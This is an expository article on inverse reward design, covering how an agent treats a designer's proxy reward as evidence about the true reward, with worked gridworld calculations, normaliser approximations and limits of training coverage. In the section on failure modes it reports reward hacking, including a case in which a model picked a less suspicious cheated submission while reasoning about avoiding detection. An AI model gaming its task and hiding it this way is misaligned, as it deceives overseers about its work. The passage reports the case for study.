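# Inverse reward design and the assumption that a proxy reward is close to the true reward

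## Written rewards, intended rewards and the idea that they are close

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, chooses actions to collect as much as it can of a numerical score called the reward. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the score. This is easy for chess, where the agent can get one point for a win. For a robot that tidies living rooms, the designer has to turn a loose idea of good behaviour into a formula, and she may well leave something out or measure the wrong thing. Inverse reward design is a way of allowing for such mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent should treat the formula as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret that evidence in light of the environments she had in mind when she wrote it.

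The proposal makes sense only if the written reward, though flawed, is close to what the designer wants. Other researchers also assume this, usually in passing. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the hand-written reward "just an approximation of the true reward function". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also start from a reward that "only approximates" the designer's own, although their theorems are far from reassuring. Neither phrase specifies how close the two rewards are, or in what sense.

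### Agents, returns and regret

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state, and a horizon, which is the number of time steps the agent has. For example, suppose a robot moves around a garden divided into squares. The states are the squares, and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. Every move succeeds. The horizon is ten steps, but the run ends early if the robot reaches the target square. The reward is +10 on the target, −1 on each square of dirt and −3 on each square of grass.

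A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each time step. One policy for the garden follows a dirt path. Another cuts across the lawn, and a third chooses between the two routes at the start with equal probability. A trajectory is what one run of a policy produces, for instance six squares of dirt and then the target. Its return is the sum of its rewards, which in this example is −6 + 10 = 4. The shortcut crosses two squares of dirt and two of grass before the target, so its return is −2 − 6 + 10 = 2.

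Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards, in which each trajectory ξ has a list of features φ(ξ) and the return is the weighted sum of those features, w·φ(ξ). In the garden, the features are counts of dirt, grass and target squares, the weights are (−1, −3, 10), and the dirt path has the features (6, 0, 1). They point out that if the designer instead described terrain by the red, green and blue values of a camera image, probably no set of weights would represent her wishes well.

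When a policy involves chance, its expected return depends on the average amount of each feature it collects. These averages are the policy's feature expectations, written φ. For the robot that chooses its route at random, they are (4, 1, 1), meaning four squares of dirt on average, one of grass, and the target every time. Its expected return is therefore −4 − 3 + 10 = 3. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return whatever the weights are, so the feature expectations can replace the whole policy in much of the mathematics.

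A policy's regret is the value lost by following it instead of the best available policy. In the garden, the best policy takes the dirt path and earns 4. Taking the short cut has a regret of 2, and choosing a route at random has a regret of 1.

All of this assumes that a reward function can express what the designer wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes this as a background assumption of the field, known as the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be restated as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The paper investigates the hypothesis, while work on inverse reward design assumes it, since the written reward can be close to the intended one only if some reward function captures the designer's aims.

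### The reward design problem

The true reward, r*, scores outcomes as the designer values them. The proxy reward, r̃, is the function she gives the agent. For linear rewards, the weights are w* and w̃. The designer has not written r* down, but both *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) assume that she knows it implicitly, because she knows the task.

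The idea that choosing a reward is a separate problem goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), by Singh, Lewis and Barto, which deals with both animals and machines. Evolution favours organisms that reproduce successfully, but an organism learns from rewards that evolution has built into it, and those rewards need not match reproductive success. Singh and colleagues therefore distinguished the fitness function, which scores an agent's whole history, from the reward function, which the agent learns from. They defined the optimal reward as the one that gives a given agent the highest expected fitness over a given range of environments.

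In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which the agent is not hungry adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Many produced more fitness than the best one that depended on hunger alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. The size of that gap mattered, because rewards that put too much weight on drinking kept the agent from eating often enough.

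The best reward to give an agent can differ from what its designer cares about because the agent has limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) showed this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* with a simulated bird that hunts worms in three dead-end corridors. They varied how many moves ahead the bird could plan and searched, at each planning depth, for the reward that led it to eat the most worms. When the bird could plan eight moves ahead, enough to find the worm from any square, no reward did better than one that only counted worms eaten. A bird that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, an extra reward for actions the bird had not tried recently helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two more moves ahead.

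Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took over the problem and moved the limitation from the agent to the designer. Their reward design problem has four parts:

- the true reward r*;
- a model of the environment in which the designer expects the agent to act, which is the training environment;
- the set of proxy rewards she can choose from;
- a model of the agent, which gives the probability of each trajectory once she has fixed the proxy and the environment.

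The designer solves the reward design problem well if the proxy she picks leads the agent to trajectories with a high true return. Because people err, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume only that she solves it approximately. Inverse reward design infers a probability distribution over true rewards from the proxy and the training environment.

The gap that Singh and colleagues found between the designer's aim and the agent's reward was useful because it made up for a weak learner. In inverse reward design, the gap is an error by the designer. A better planner doesn't need the useful kind of gap, as the bird example showed, but better planning doesn't correct the designer's error.

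In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described how a company that wants to sell tidying robots might design their reward. The company builds a giant warehouse and fits out the inside to cover the range of homes its customers might have. It hires roboticists and gives them a loose specification, and they adjust the reward and the planning method until the robot behaves well in the warehouse. The robot is then used in real homes, which are the deployment environment. According to *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, designers usually look for a single proxy that works across all the training environments.

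### Two ways for a good proxy to fail

A proxy can pass every test and still fail in deployment because the designer left something out. Suppose the true weights include −100 for each square of lava. The test garden has no lava and the designer never thinks of it, so the proxy's weight on lava is zero. The robot is then deployed in a garden with the same dirt path and a new route that crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava. Under the proxy, the new route is worth 8 and the old path 4, so the robot takes the new route. Its true return is −92, compared with 4 for the old path, which is a regret of 96. The lava example comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who class it as a negative side effect, but the numbers here are only for illustration.

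The other standard failure can occur even when the designer has left no term out of the reward. It arises when two features are correlated in training but not in deployment. In another example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot has two terrain sensors that always agree in training, so it behaves the same there whichever sensor's readings the proxy rewards. In deployment, some cells register as target on one sensor and as grass on the other. If the proxy mainly rewards the readings of the sensor that registers a target, and those cells are nearer than the real target, the robot heads for them. They call this reward hacking, and compare it to a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, although points and winning had seemed to go together. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes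 a run from 2026 in which the model chose a less suspicious submission over a near-perfect but obviously cheated one, reasoning explicitly about how to avoid detection.

In both garden examples, the designer's proxy led to the best possible behaviour everywhere she checked, and on that evidence it would be odd to call it a bad approximation. Whether it was close to the true reward depends on what "close" means.

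### Three readings of closeness

The proxy-closeness assumption is that a designer's proxy reward is close to the true reward in a sense that makes it a useful guide. At least three different claims fit that description.

The most natural reading of "approximation" is closeness in value, meaning that the two functions give similar scores to the same states or trajectories. In the lava example, they agree exactly on dirt, grass and target, and differ by 100 on lava. If one square in a thousand is lava, the average difference per square is 0.1 but the largest is 100, so even this reading requires choosing how to measure distance. Scale also matters, because doubling every weight changes nearly every score but leaves the best policy unchanged.

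Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume what can be called closeness in tested behaviour. A designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to better behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. This does not directly restrict the scores themselves, so a proxy may contain absurd numbers as long as the agent does well with it where the designer tried it. The assumption also implies nothing about behaviour in other environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make use of this limitation, because an agent that knows which environments the designer used can work out which parts of the proxy she had no occasion to check.

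A third possibility is that the proxy is close to the true reward in information, meaning that learning the proxy narrows down what the true reward could be. Hadfield-Menell suggested something similar on AXRP, that reward functions may be an information-dense source of evidence about the reward the designer means. Marklund and colleagues quantify this with mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the true reward were equally likely to be any of eight candidates, identifying it would take three bits. A proxy that always narrowed the eight to two equally likely candidates would provide two of those bits.

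They count bits because a designer has to supply them, whether through code or through thousands of human judgements. They prove that if she conveys her wishes in a message of fixed length, it must have at least as many bits as the mutual information between the true reward and the resulting proxy. They then argue that making a sufficiently capable agent behave safely would take an impractically large number of bits if its reward is fixed and depends only on outcomes. That conclusion holds under specific conditions on the environment and the reward. If those conditions are realistic, a proxy could carry a lot of information about the true reward and still carry far less than safety requires.

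A proxy reward can produce good behaviour even when its scores differ from those of the true reward. The thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues found gives scores unlike those of the fitness function, yet it produces more fitness than a reward based on fitness alone. Similar scores also don't guarantee good behaviour. If a proxy is right on 999 squares out of a thousand but overrates the remaining one, it can lead the robot to that square.

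The amount of information a proxy carries about the true reward is also an unreliable measure of how close the two are. Suppose the proxy is −r*, the true reward with its sign reversed. Anyone who knew about the reversal could recover r* perfectly, but an agent that maximises the proxy does as badly as possible by the designer's standards. Conversely, in a test garden where the only route to the target is a dirt path, any proxy that rewards the target highly enough produces perfect behaviour. The designer could set the weight on grass to any value without seeing a difference, so an observer would have little reason to trust the value she chose.

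Evidence for one kind of closeness is not necessarily evidence for another. A designer who has watched her robot succeed in the warehouse has evidence of closeness in tested behaviour, and how far that evidence extends depends on what her tests covered and how reliably people choose proxies. What the agent can learn from her choice of proxy, and how it should act on the remaining uncertainty, are questions of inference. A mathematical guarantee looks most feasible for closeness in value, but it would require a suitable distance between reward functions and a theorem showing that a small distance implies small regret.

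## How inverse reward design infers the true reward

Suppose the garden robot receives the weights dirt −1, grass −3 and lava −1. Under inverse reward design, it treats these weights as evidence of what their designer wanted, rather than as its goal. It assumes she chose them with a particular garden in mind, and infers from that choice what she wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an inverse reward design problem as a tuple with five parts, ⟨R, M, R̃, π(· | r̃, M), r̃⟩. Three come from the reward design problem: the training environment M (an MDP without its reward), the set R̃ of proxies the designer could have written, and the agent model π. The other two are the set R of reward functions that might be the true one and the proxy r̃ that the designer wrote.

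The true reward r* is some member of R, and the agent has to know every part of the tuple, which is demanding. The company with the warehouse would have to give its robot a model of the warehouse along with the reward, because if the engineers had tuned the same reward in an open field, it would be evidence of different wishes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* points out that R and R̃ can differ. For example, a designer may be able to set only three terrain weights even though she also cares about flower beds and sleeping cats.

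The tuple doesn't specify how the designer makes mistakes, and the robot can't infer anything about the true reward without a model of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues provide this model in their Assumption 1, the closeness in tested behaviour described earlier. It says that the more true reward the robot earns in training with a given proxy, the more likely the designer is to write that proxy. The rest of the method turns this assumption into a formula and applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

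### From a proxy to its probability

In a small example of the calculation, the training garden has two routes to the target. Route A crosses four squares of dirt, and route B crosses two squares of grass. The target is worth the same by either route, so the example leaves out its reward. The agent knows that dirt is worth −1 per square, but not whether grass is worth −1 or −3, or whether lava is worth −1 or −4. There are therefore four candidates for the true reward, and the agent starts by giving each a probability of a quarter. The designer could have chosen any of these four as her proxy, and she chose the one with grass at −3 and lava at −1.

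A reward function is not a trajectory and has no return of its own, so the model scores it by the behaviour it would produce. The calculation therefore begins with the planner, meaning the designer's picture of how the robot will act on a given proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a planner that usually, though not always, picks good trajectories:

π(ξ | w̃, M) ∝ exp(w̃·φ(ξ))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Under the proxy with grass −3, route A has a total reward of −4 and route B has −6. Since e⁻⁴ is about 7.4 times e⁻⁶, this planner takes route A 88% of the time and route B 12% of the time. Researchers call the formula the maximum-entropy distribution because it is the most spread out of all the distributions with the same feature expectations. It suits gardens like this one, where every move succeeds. In an environment with chance events, it gives too much weight to trajectories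 that end well by luck, because it treats chance outcomes as if the planner could choose them.

In principle, the method also works without a maximum-entropy planner. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* adapts the model to a robot that follows an exactly optimal trajectory for its proxy, and the example here does the same. With either proxy that sets grass to −3, the robot takes route A, which is worth −4, over route B, which is worth −6. With either proxy that sets grass to −1, it takes route B, which is now worth −2, over route A, which is still worth −4.

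The next step is to summarise the robot's behaviour in the training environment under the proxy w̃ by its feature expectations, φ̃. For the designer's proxy, φ̃ is four squares of dirt, no grass and no lava. The true value of that behaviour is w*·φ̃. An infallible designer would always write a proxy that makes this number as large as possible. The designer in the model is Boltzmann-rational, which means that better proxies are exponentially more likely:

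P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

This is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence under a given hypothesis. A later section considers whether real designers behave this way. The parameter β controls how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and when β is large she almost always picks one of the best. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers who model human feedback this way typically set the parameter to a constant, whatever the type or quality of the feedback. In the likelihood, β and w* appear only as a product, so doubling all the true weights has the same effect as doubling β. Fixing β therefore means making an assumption about how large the true weights are.

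The proxy's numbers affect the formula only through φ̃, so a proxy with −300 for grass would have had the same likelihood as the actual proxy under each candidate.

### The normaliser and the posterior

To turn the proportionality into a probability, the agent has to divide by the total over every proxy the designer could have written. This total is the normaliser:

Z̃(w*) = Σ exp(β w*·φᵢ)

Here φᵢ stands for the feature expectations that the i-th proxy would produce, and the sum becomes an integral if the weights can vary continuously. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate w after the agent has seen the proxy, which is the posterior:

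P(w* = w | w̃, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w) × P(w)

The last factor, P(w), is the prior, the probability that the agent gave to w beforehand.

With β = 1, the numerator in the example is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, for all four candidates, because four squares of dirt are worth −4 under each of them. All the information therefore comes from the normaliser, Z̃. If grass is really worth −3, two of the four proxies lead to behaviour worth −4 and the other two to behaviour worth −6, so Z̃ is 2e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁶, or about 0.042. If grass is really worth −1, the two proxies that lead to route B produce behaviour worth −2, which is better than the −4 the designer got, and Z̃ rises to 2e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻², or about 0.307.

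| True grass weight | True lava weight | True value of A | True value of B | Normaliser | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −4 | −6 | 0.042 | 0.44 |
| −3 | −4 | −4 | −6 | 0.042 | 0.44 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 | 0.307 | 0.06 |
| −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0.307 | 0.06 |

The agent now believes with probability 0.88 that grass is worth −3. A designer with that preference would have an 88% chance of writing a proxy that leads to the dirt route, while a designer who didn't mind grass would have only a 12% chance of writing one, by mistake. The agent's belief about lava stays at 50/50 because neither training route crosses lava.

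With the maximum-entropy planner, the same calculation gives about 0.41 and 0.09 instead of 0.44 and 0.06. That planner sometimes takes the wrong route whatever the proxy, so the designer's choice affects the outcome less and is weaker evidence. Assuming a more reliable designer, with a higher β, changes the result much more than switching planners does. With the exact planner, the odds in favour of grass −3 are e^(2β) to 1, or about 7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 400 to 1 at β = 3. The belief about lava does not change at any value of β.

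The lava result also shows that the model doesn't assume the proxy weights are close in value to the true ones. The designer wrote −1 for lava, but the agent in the example thinks −1 no more likely than −4, because the likelihood contains no measure of the distance between w̃ and w*. It would have reached the same posterior if she had written −4. Anyone who took her numbers to be roughly right would think −1 more likely, perhaps much more likely. A modeller who believed that designers write sensible numbers even for terrain they never test could add a term that favours true weights near the written ones, but that would be an additional assumption and would need its own evidence.

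The agent began with two bits of uncertainty because it had four equally likely candidates. The posterior has about 1.53 bits left, so the proxy supplied a little under half a bit of information. Even a perfectly reliable designer could have supplied no more than one bit in this garden, because the agent can learn from the proxy only which of the two routes it leads to.

Z̃ is a sum over proxies with the true reward held fixed. It is easy to confuse with the normaliser in Bayes' rule, which is a sum over candidate true rewards with the proxy held fixed and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. One of the NeurIPS reviewers confused the two and worried that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had muddled the paper's core idea, but raised the score after they clarified the section.

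The posterior depends on which proxies are included in the sum. In the example, half of the available proxies lead to each route. Suppose instead that the designer had ten proxies to choose from and nine of them led to route A, while the four candidates for the true reward stayed the same. Then even a designer who preferred the grass would write a proxy for the dirt route about 55% of the time, because there are so many. Seeing one is therefore weaker evidence, and the agent's belief in grass −3 is 0.64 instead of 0.88. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat R̃ as known, but in practice somebody has to decide which proxies a designer could have written.

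The inference also depends on the prior, P(w*). One of the paper's reviewers asked what to do about it, while acknowledging that there would be no universal answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or a reasonable approximation to it. In the example, if grass were really worth −2.5, the agent could still settle on the candidate value of −3 and do well. But if the designer liked seeing the robot on the grass, no candidate would be close to the true reward, and more evidence would not help.

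### Why the normaliser is hard to compute

The calculation can be done by hand with four proxies and two routes, but one of the experiments in the 2017 paper used 50 features. Even if each of the 50 weights could take only two values, there would be 2⁵⁰ proxies, more than a thousand trillion. For each one, the agent would have to solve a planning problem to work out what a robot acting on that proxy would do in the training environment.

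Statisticians call a likelihood like this doubly intractable. Most Bayesian models have one total that nobody can compute, the sum over all hypotheses in Bayes' rule. The standard way round it is to use a sampling program that moves from hypothesis to hypothesis and needs only the ratio of their posterior probabilities. The unknown total is the same for both hypotheses, so it cancels. In inverse reward design, the likelihood contains a second unknown total, Z̃(w), which doesn't cancel because it is different for every candidate w. In the garden example, it was 0.042 for one grass weight and 0.307 for the other, and the inference depended entirely on that difference.

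In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey describe the same difficulty for robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections rather than written rewards. Such a robot has to reason over all the trajectories a person could have provided and all the rewards the person could have in mind. The paper sorts earlier ways of approximating the normaliser into three classes and compares their theoretical strengths and weaknesses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

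### Sampling some of the proxies

The first approximation replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The agent draws N sets of weights, plans with each one in the training environment, and records the resulting feature expectations φᵢ. It can do this once and reuse the results for every candidate, since what a proxy makes the robot do doesn't depend on the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in practice that it helped to add one more term for the candidate w itself:

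Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ)

In this formula, φ_w is what the robot would collect if it planned with w directly, so the extra term requires solving one more planning problem for each candidate.

"Inverse Reward Design" does not explain why the extra term helps, but the garden example suggests a reason. Suppose the agent samples three proxies and all three happen to have grass −3. Every sampled proxy then leads to route A, and without the extra term each candidate gets a likelihood of one third. The agent can't tell the candidates apart because it has no example of the better behaviour that a designer with grass −1 could have obtained. The extra term supplies that example by planning with the candidate itself. Belief in grass −3 then rises from 0.50 to 0.72, closer to the correct 0.88. The extra term counts one proxy more often than it should, but this error shrinks as the sample grows.

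The first term of the normaliser must have the same form as the others, with both the exponential and β. At least one text copy of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues omits β from this term, so an implementation needs to restore whatever is missing. Setting β = 0 is a quick check. The designer then chooses at random, which gives no information, so every term should equal 1 and the posterior should equal the prior. If the first term is exp(w·φ_w), the normaliser still varies between candidates, and the agent appears to learn from noise. Leaving out the exponential is worse because it can produce a negative probability. For a candidate with grass −1, w·φ_w is −2, and the normaliser with the three sampled proxies above would be about −1.95.

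### Pretending to have demonstrations

The second approximation drops the sum over proxies and sums over trajectories instead:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

The sum inside the brackets runs over every trajectory the robot could take in the training environment. There may be a vast number of them, but in a garden where every move succeeds, the robot can compute the sum one time step at a time, working back from the end of the run, much as it does when planning. It no longer has to consider which other proxy rewards the designer might have written.

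This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older problem in which an agent watches somebody act and infers the reward she is pursuing. In the maximum-entropy version, the probability of one demonstration ξ is exp(w·φ(ξ)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all trajectories. For several independent demonstrations, the agent multiplies the probabilities. With β demonstrations whose features average φ̃, the product is exp(β w·φ̃) divided by that sum raised to the power β, which is exactly the approximate likelihood.

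The agent can therefore plan with the proxy in the training environment, compute the resulting feature expectations φ̃, and proceed as if an expert had given it β demonstrations with those features. The more reliable the designer, the larger the number of demonstrations β, which need not be a whole number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this reduction is unsurprising because they view a proxy as only a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment. One NeurIPS reviewer singled out this reading of the method as a pleasant surprise.

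In the two-route garden, the approximation happens to be exact. One pretended demonstration of the dirt route again gives 0.44 and 0.06, because the four proxies are evenly divided between the two routes, so counting routes is equivalent to counting proxies. The two methods give different results with the ten proxies described earlier, nine of which led to route A, the dirt route. The exact calculation gives 0.64 for grass −3, while the approximation still gives 0.88. The approximation does not account for the fact that nearly every proxy the designer could have written would have sent the robot along the dirt, so in such cases the agent becomes more confident than the designer's choice warrants.

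### Shifting the features

The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. A designer could count the squares of dirt on a route from zero or start every count at three, and her wishes would be the same. An inference method should give the same answer in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that theirs does, both for the exact posterior and for the version that uses pretended demonstrations.

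Suppose the features of every trajectory change from φ(ξ) to φ(ξ) + φ₀, with the same φ₀ for all of them. Under any proxy, every return changes by the same amount, w̃·φ₀. The order of the trajectories stays as it was, so an exact planner behaves as before. The maximum-entropy planner does too, since every exponential picks up the same factor, exp(w̃·φ₀), which cancels when the planner's probabilities are made to add up to one. Behaviour is therefore unchanged under every proxy, and each proxy's feature expectations simply grow by φ₀. Putting the new values into the likelihood gives

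exp(β w·φ₀) exp(β w·φ̃) / Σ exp(β w·φ₀) exp(β w·φᵢ) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Σ exp(β w·φᵢ)

The factor exp(β w·φ₀) does not depend on the proxy, so it comes out of the sum in the denominator and cancels with the same factor in the numerator. The shift therefore leaves the likelihood and the posterior unchanged. In the version with demonstrations, the sum over trajectories gains the factor exp(w·φ₀), which becomes exp(β w·φ₀) when raised to the power β and cancels in the same way.

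In the garden, the shift could be a strip of three dirt squares that the robot has to cross before the two routes divide. Every return falls by 3, and the posterior stays at 0.44 and 0.06. Without the normaliser, rewards that give high scores to everything would have an advantage. A candidate that valued dirt at +100 would give the designer's dirt route a very high score, and the agent would favour that candidate even in a garden where every possible route was dirt. Dividing by Z̃ removes this advantage because the candidate also raises the scores of all the alternatives.

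The proof needs the shift to be the same for every trajectory. When features accumulate step by step, adding a constant at each step meets this condition only if all runs have the same length. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a fixed horizon. In the two-route garden the runs differ in length, so adding one unit of dirt to every step would add four units to route A and two to route B. The designer's proxy would then value both routes at −8, and the agent could no longer learn anything from the choice between them. Anyone setting up such a problem has to pad the shorter runs with idle steps or choose each feature's zero point carefully.

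### Behaviour as evidence, and rewards as evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design both infer a reward that nobody has observed. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent takes what a person did as evidence and compares it with everything else she could have done, while in inverse reward design it compares the formula she wrote with the other formulas she could have written. The approximation with demonstrations works as well as it does because it keeps the behaviour that the formula leads to, but it loses some information because it discards the alternative formulas.

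A written reward also has the practical advantage that the designer doesn't have to be able to do the task, because the agent generates the demonstrations itself by planning. A designer who can't drive a robot across a garden may still know which of two routes she prefers when she sees them. The drawback is that an error in the planner model can make the agent misjudge what she wants. If the agent predicts that a proxy would have led to the dirt route, but the real robot crossed the grass in the designer's tests, it will draw the wrong conclusion about what she approved of.

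Inverse reward design also differs from inverse reinforcement learning in what the person is trying to do. In the interview on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as though they didn't know the robot was watching. His example is a robot that observes somebody's morning routine. If it infers her reward and naively pursues it as its own, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. She would like coffee to be ready when she has finished washing. People who know that a robot is learning from them tend to change what they do to be more informative. A designer writes a reward to influence what the robot will do later, so her choice is communication from the start. Hadfield-Menell counts inverse reward design as one kind of assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.

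Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to pragmatics, the study of how people interpret words in context. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are. The words don't strictly imply this, but a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Formal models of this reasoning start with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. A speaker picks words that will give the literal listener the right idea. The real listener then works out what such a speaker must have meant.

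In inverse reward design, the literal listener is a robot that simply maximises the proxy. The speaker is the designer, who picks a proxy that makes this robot behave well in the training environment. The real listener is the agent that runs inverse reward design. When it sees the weight of −3 on grass, it reasons that a designer who didn't mind grass would probably have written a proxy that sent the robot over it. The agent reasons from the alternatives the designer passed over, just as the listener in the apples example reasons from the unspoken "all". These alternatives appear as terms in the formula's normaliser.

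The comparison also shows a limit of the model. Speakers in ordinary conversation choose their words expecting to be interpreted pragmatically, but the designer in the 2017 model expects the robot to take her proxy literally. If she learned that the robot would reinterpret it, she might exaggerate some weights for emphasis, or set a weight on lava only as a message to the robot, even though that weight made no difference in her tests. The robot would then be wrong to ignore the lava weight, and the likelihood would no longer describe how she chose it.

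## What the training environments can and cannot reveal

In the two-route garden, the robot learned nothing about lava because neither route crossed any. The same reasoning applies to any environment and set of features, and rearranging the likelihood shows which facts about the true weights a proxy can reveal.

### Changes that cancel

The likelihood of a proxy is exp(β w*·φ̃) divided by the sum of exp(β w*·φᵢ) over every proxy the designer could have written. Dividing both by the numerator gives

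P(w̃ | w*, M) = 1 / Σ exp(β w*·(φᵢ − φ̃))

The true weights now appear only in products with φᵢ − φ̃, the difference between what the robot would have collected under another proxy and what it collects under the designer's. Suppose the true weights were w* + u instead of w*, where u is orthogonal to all of these differences, meaning u·(φᵢ − φ̃) = 0 for every i. Every term in the sum keeps its value, so the likelihood is the same for w* + u as for w*, at any β. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between the two candidates then equal their prior odds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shifted the features of every trajectory instead of the weights, and used nearly the same algebra to prove that the posterior is unchanged.

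The prior can still link one weight to another. If the robot initially believes that people who mind grass usually mind flower beds too, evidence about grass will change its belief about flower beds, even in a garden without flowers. But that conclusion about flower beds depends entirely on the prior, and the designer's choice of proxy would not correct it if it were wrong.

In the test garden, the routes differ only in that route A has four squares of dirt and route B has two of grass. The robot knew in advance that dirt was worth −1. Without that knowledge, it could not have distinguished weights of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass from weights of 0 and −1, because route A is better by 2 under both. If the deployment garden then offered a choice between four squares of dirt and one of grass, the grass would be better by 1 under the first pair of weights, but the dirt would be better by 1 under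 the second. The robot would have no evidence about which to choose, even though both kinds of terrain were in the test garden.

Coverage is the extent to which the training environments test the distinctions that matter in deployment. The number of different behaviours that the available proxies produce sets a rough upper limit on coverage, because n behaviours have at most n − 1 independent differences between them. With 50 features, the designer's proxies would have to produce at least 51 different behaviours before the likelihood could respond to every possible change in the weights.

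Coverage is also a matter of degree. If u·(φᵢ − φ̃) lies between −ε and ε for every i, the change u alters the likelihood by a factor of at most exp(βε). A small difference in behaviour is therefore weak evidence unless the designer is very reliable (large β).

### Features that training leaves undetermined

Lava is the simplest case because it is absent from training. Its count is zero under every proxy, so changing its weight has no effect on the inference.

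Training environments can lack something that has no feature of its own in the reward function. In a harder version of their experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the indicator for each terrain with 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's hidden terrain type. Lava, which was absent from training, had no weight of its own, but its readings followed a different pattern from those of dirt, grass and target. Many sets of weights that would have produced much the same behaviour in training therefore gave lava very different values.

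Two features that always occur together cause a different problem, because the robot can't tell how the weight is divided between them. In the earlier example of two sensors that always agree in training, each sensor gives a dirt, a grass and a target reading, so the robot has six features. The designer would be equally likely to write any given proxy whether the true weights on the two target readings were 10 and 0, 5 and 5, 0 and 10, or 50 and −40, because only their sum affects the likelihood. The same holds for dirt and for grass, so the robot can learn at most three sums, not the six individual weights.

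Real sensors would sometimes disagree, but this would help only a little. Suppose the average number of disagreements per run differs by at most 0.01 between any two behaviours. Moving 10 units of weight from one sensor to the other then changes the likelihood by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1, when β is 1. At β = 50, the limit rises to about 148. An agent that overestimates the designer's reliability could therefore draw a firm conclusion from a difference she would never have noticed.

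A feature can also appear in every test without affecting which behaviour a proxy selects. Suppose the garden has a third route, a detour over six squares of dirt and one of flowers. The designer can assign −1 or −3 to grass and −1 or −4 to flowers, and dirt is fixed at −1. The detour is the worst route under all four proxies, so a robot that plans exactly never takes it and never crosses flowers. Her proxy therefore gives no evidence of how much she values flowers, even if she saw them in every test.

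The maximum-entropy planner reveals a little about the flower weight here, because it sometimes takes bad routes. It takes the detour 4% of the time if the designer writes −3 for grass and −1 for flowers, but only 0.2% of the time if she changes the flower weight to −4. Suppose she writes −3 and −1, and the robot initially considers the same four combinations equally likely to be the true weights. At β = 1, its belief that flowers are really worth −1 rises from 50% to 52%. This update is justified only if the robot entered the flowers about 4% of the time during her tests and she took that into account. An exact planner would never have entered them, so the tests would have given no evidence for the update.

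The target's weight cannot be inferred from this garden, even though reaching the target was the task. Every route ends on the target exactly once, so its weight cancels under either planner. If a deployed robot could reach a target only by crossing a wide lawn, and could also stay put, it could not infer from these tests whether the trip was worthwhile.

Adding another kind of feedback does not remove the problem if it comes from the same environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies people who teach a reward through demonstrations, corrections, emergency stops or comparisons between trajectories. It considers two environments with the same features and true reward. If the second offers a difference in features that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce, then some wrong reward is consistent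 with all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second. The theorem covers feedback on trajectories rather than written proxies, but proxies have the same limit because the behaviours they select consist of trajectories from the same environment.

Larian and colleagues give an example of two small grids that contain the same two kinds of cell and differ only in layout. One grid leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards than the other. Even if a designer checks that every terrain appears in her tests, the robot may never have had to choose between them.

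### One proxy for each environment

The obvious remedy is to test in more environments, but when a single proxy has to work in all of them, a fix for one can break another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* proposes that the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and leave it to the robot to combine them. If she writes each one with only the true reward and that environment in mind, the likelihoods multiply:

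P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M_N)

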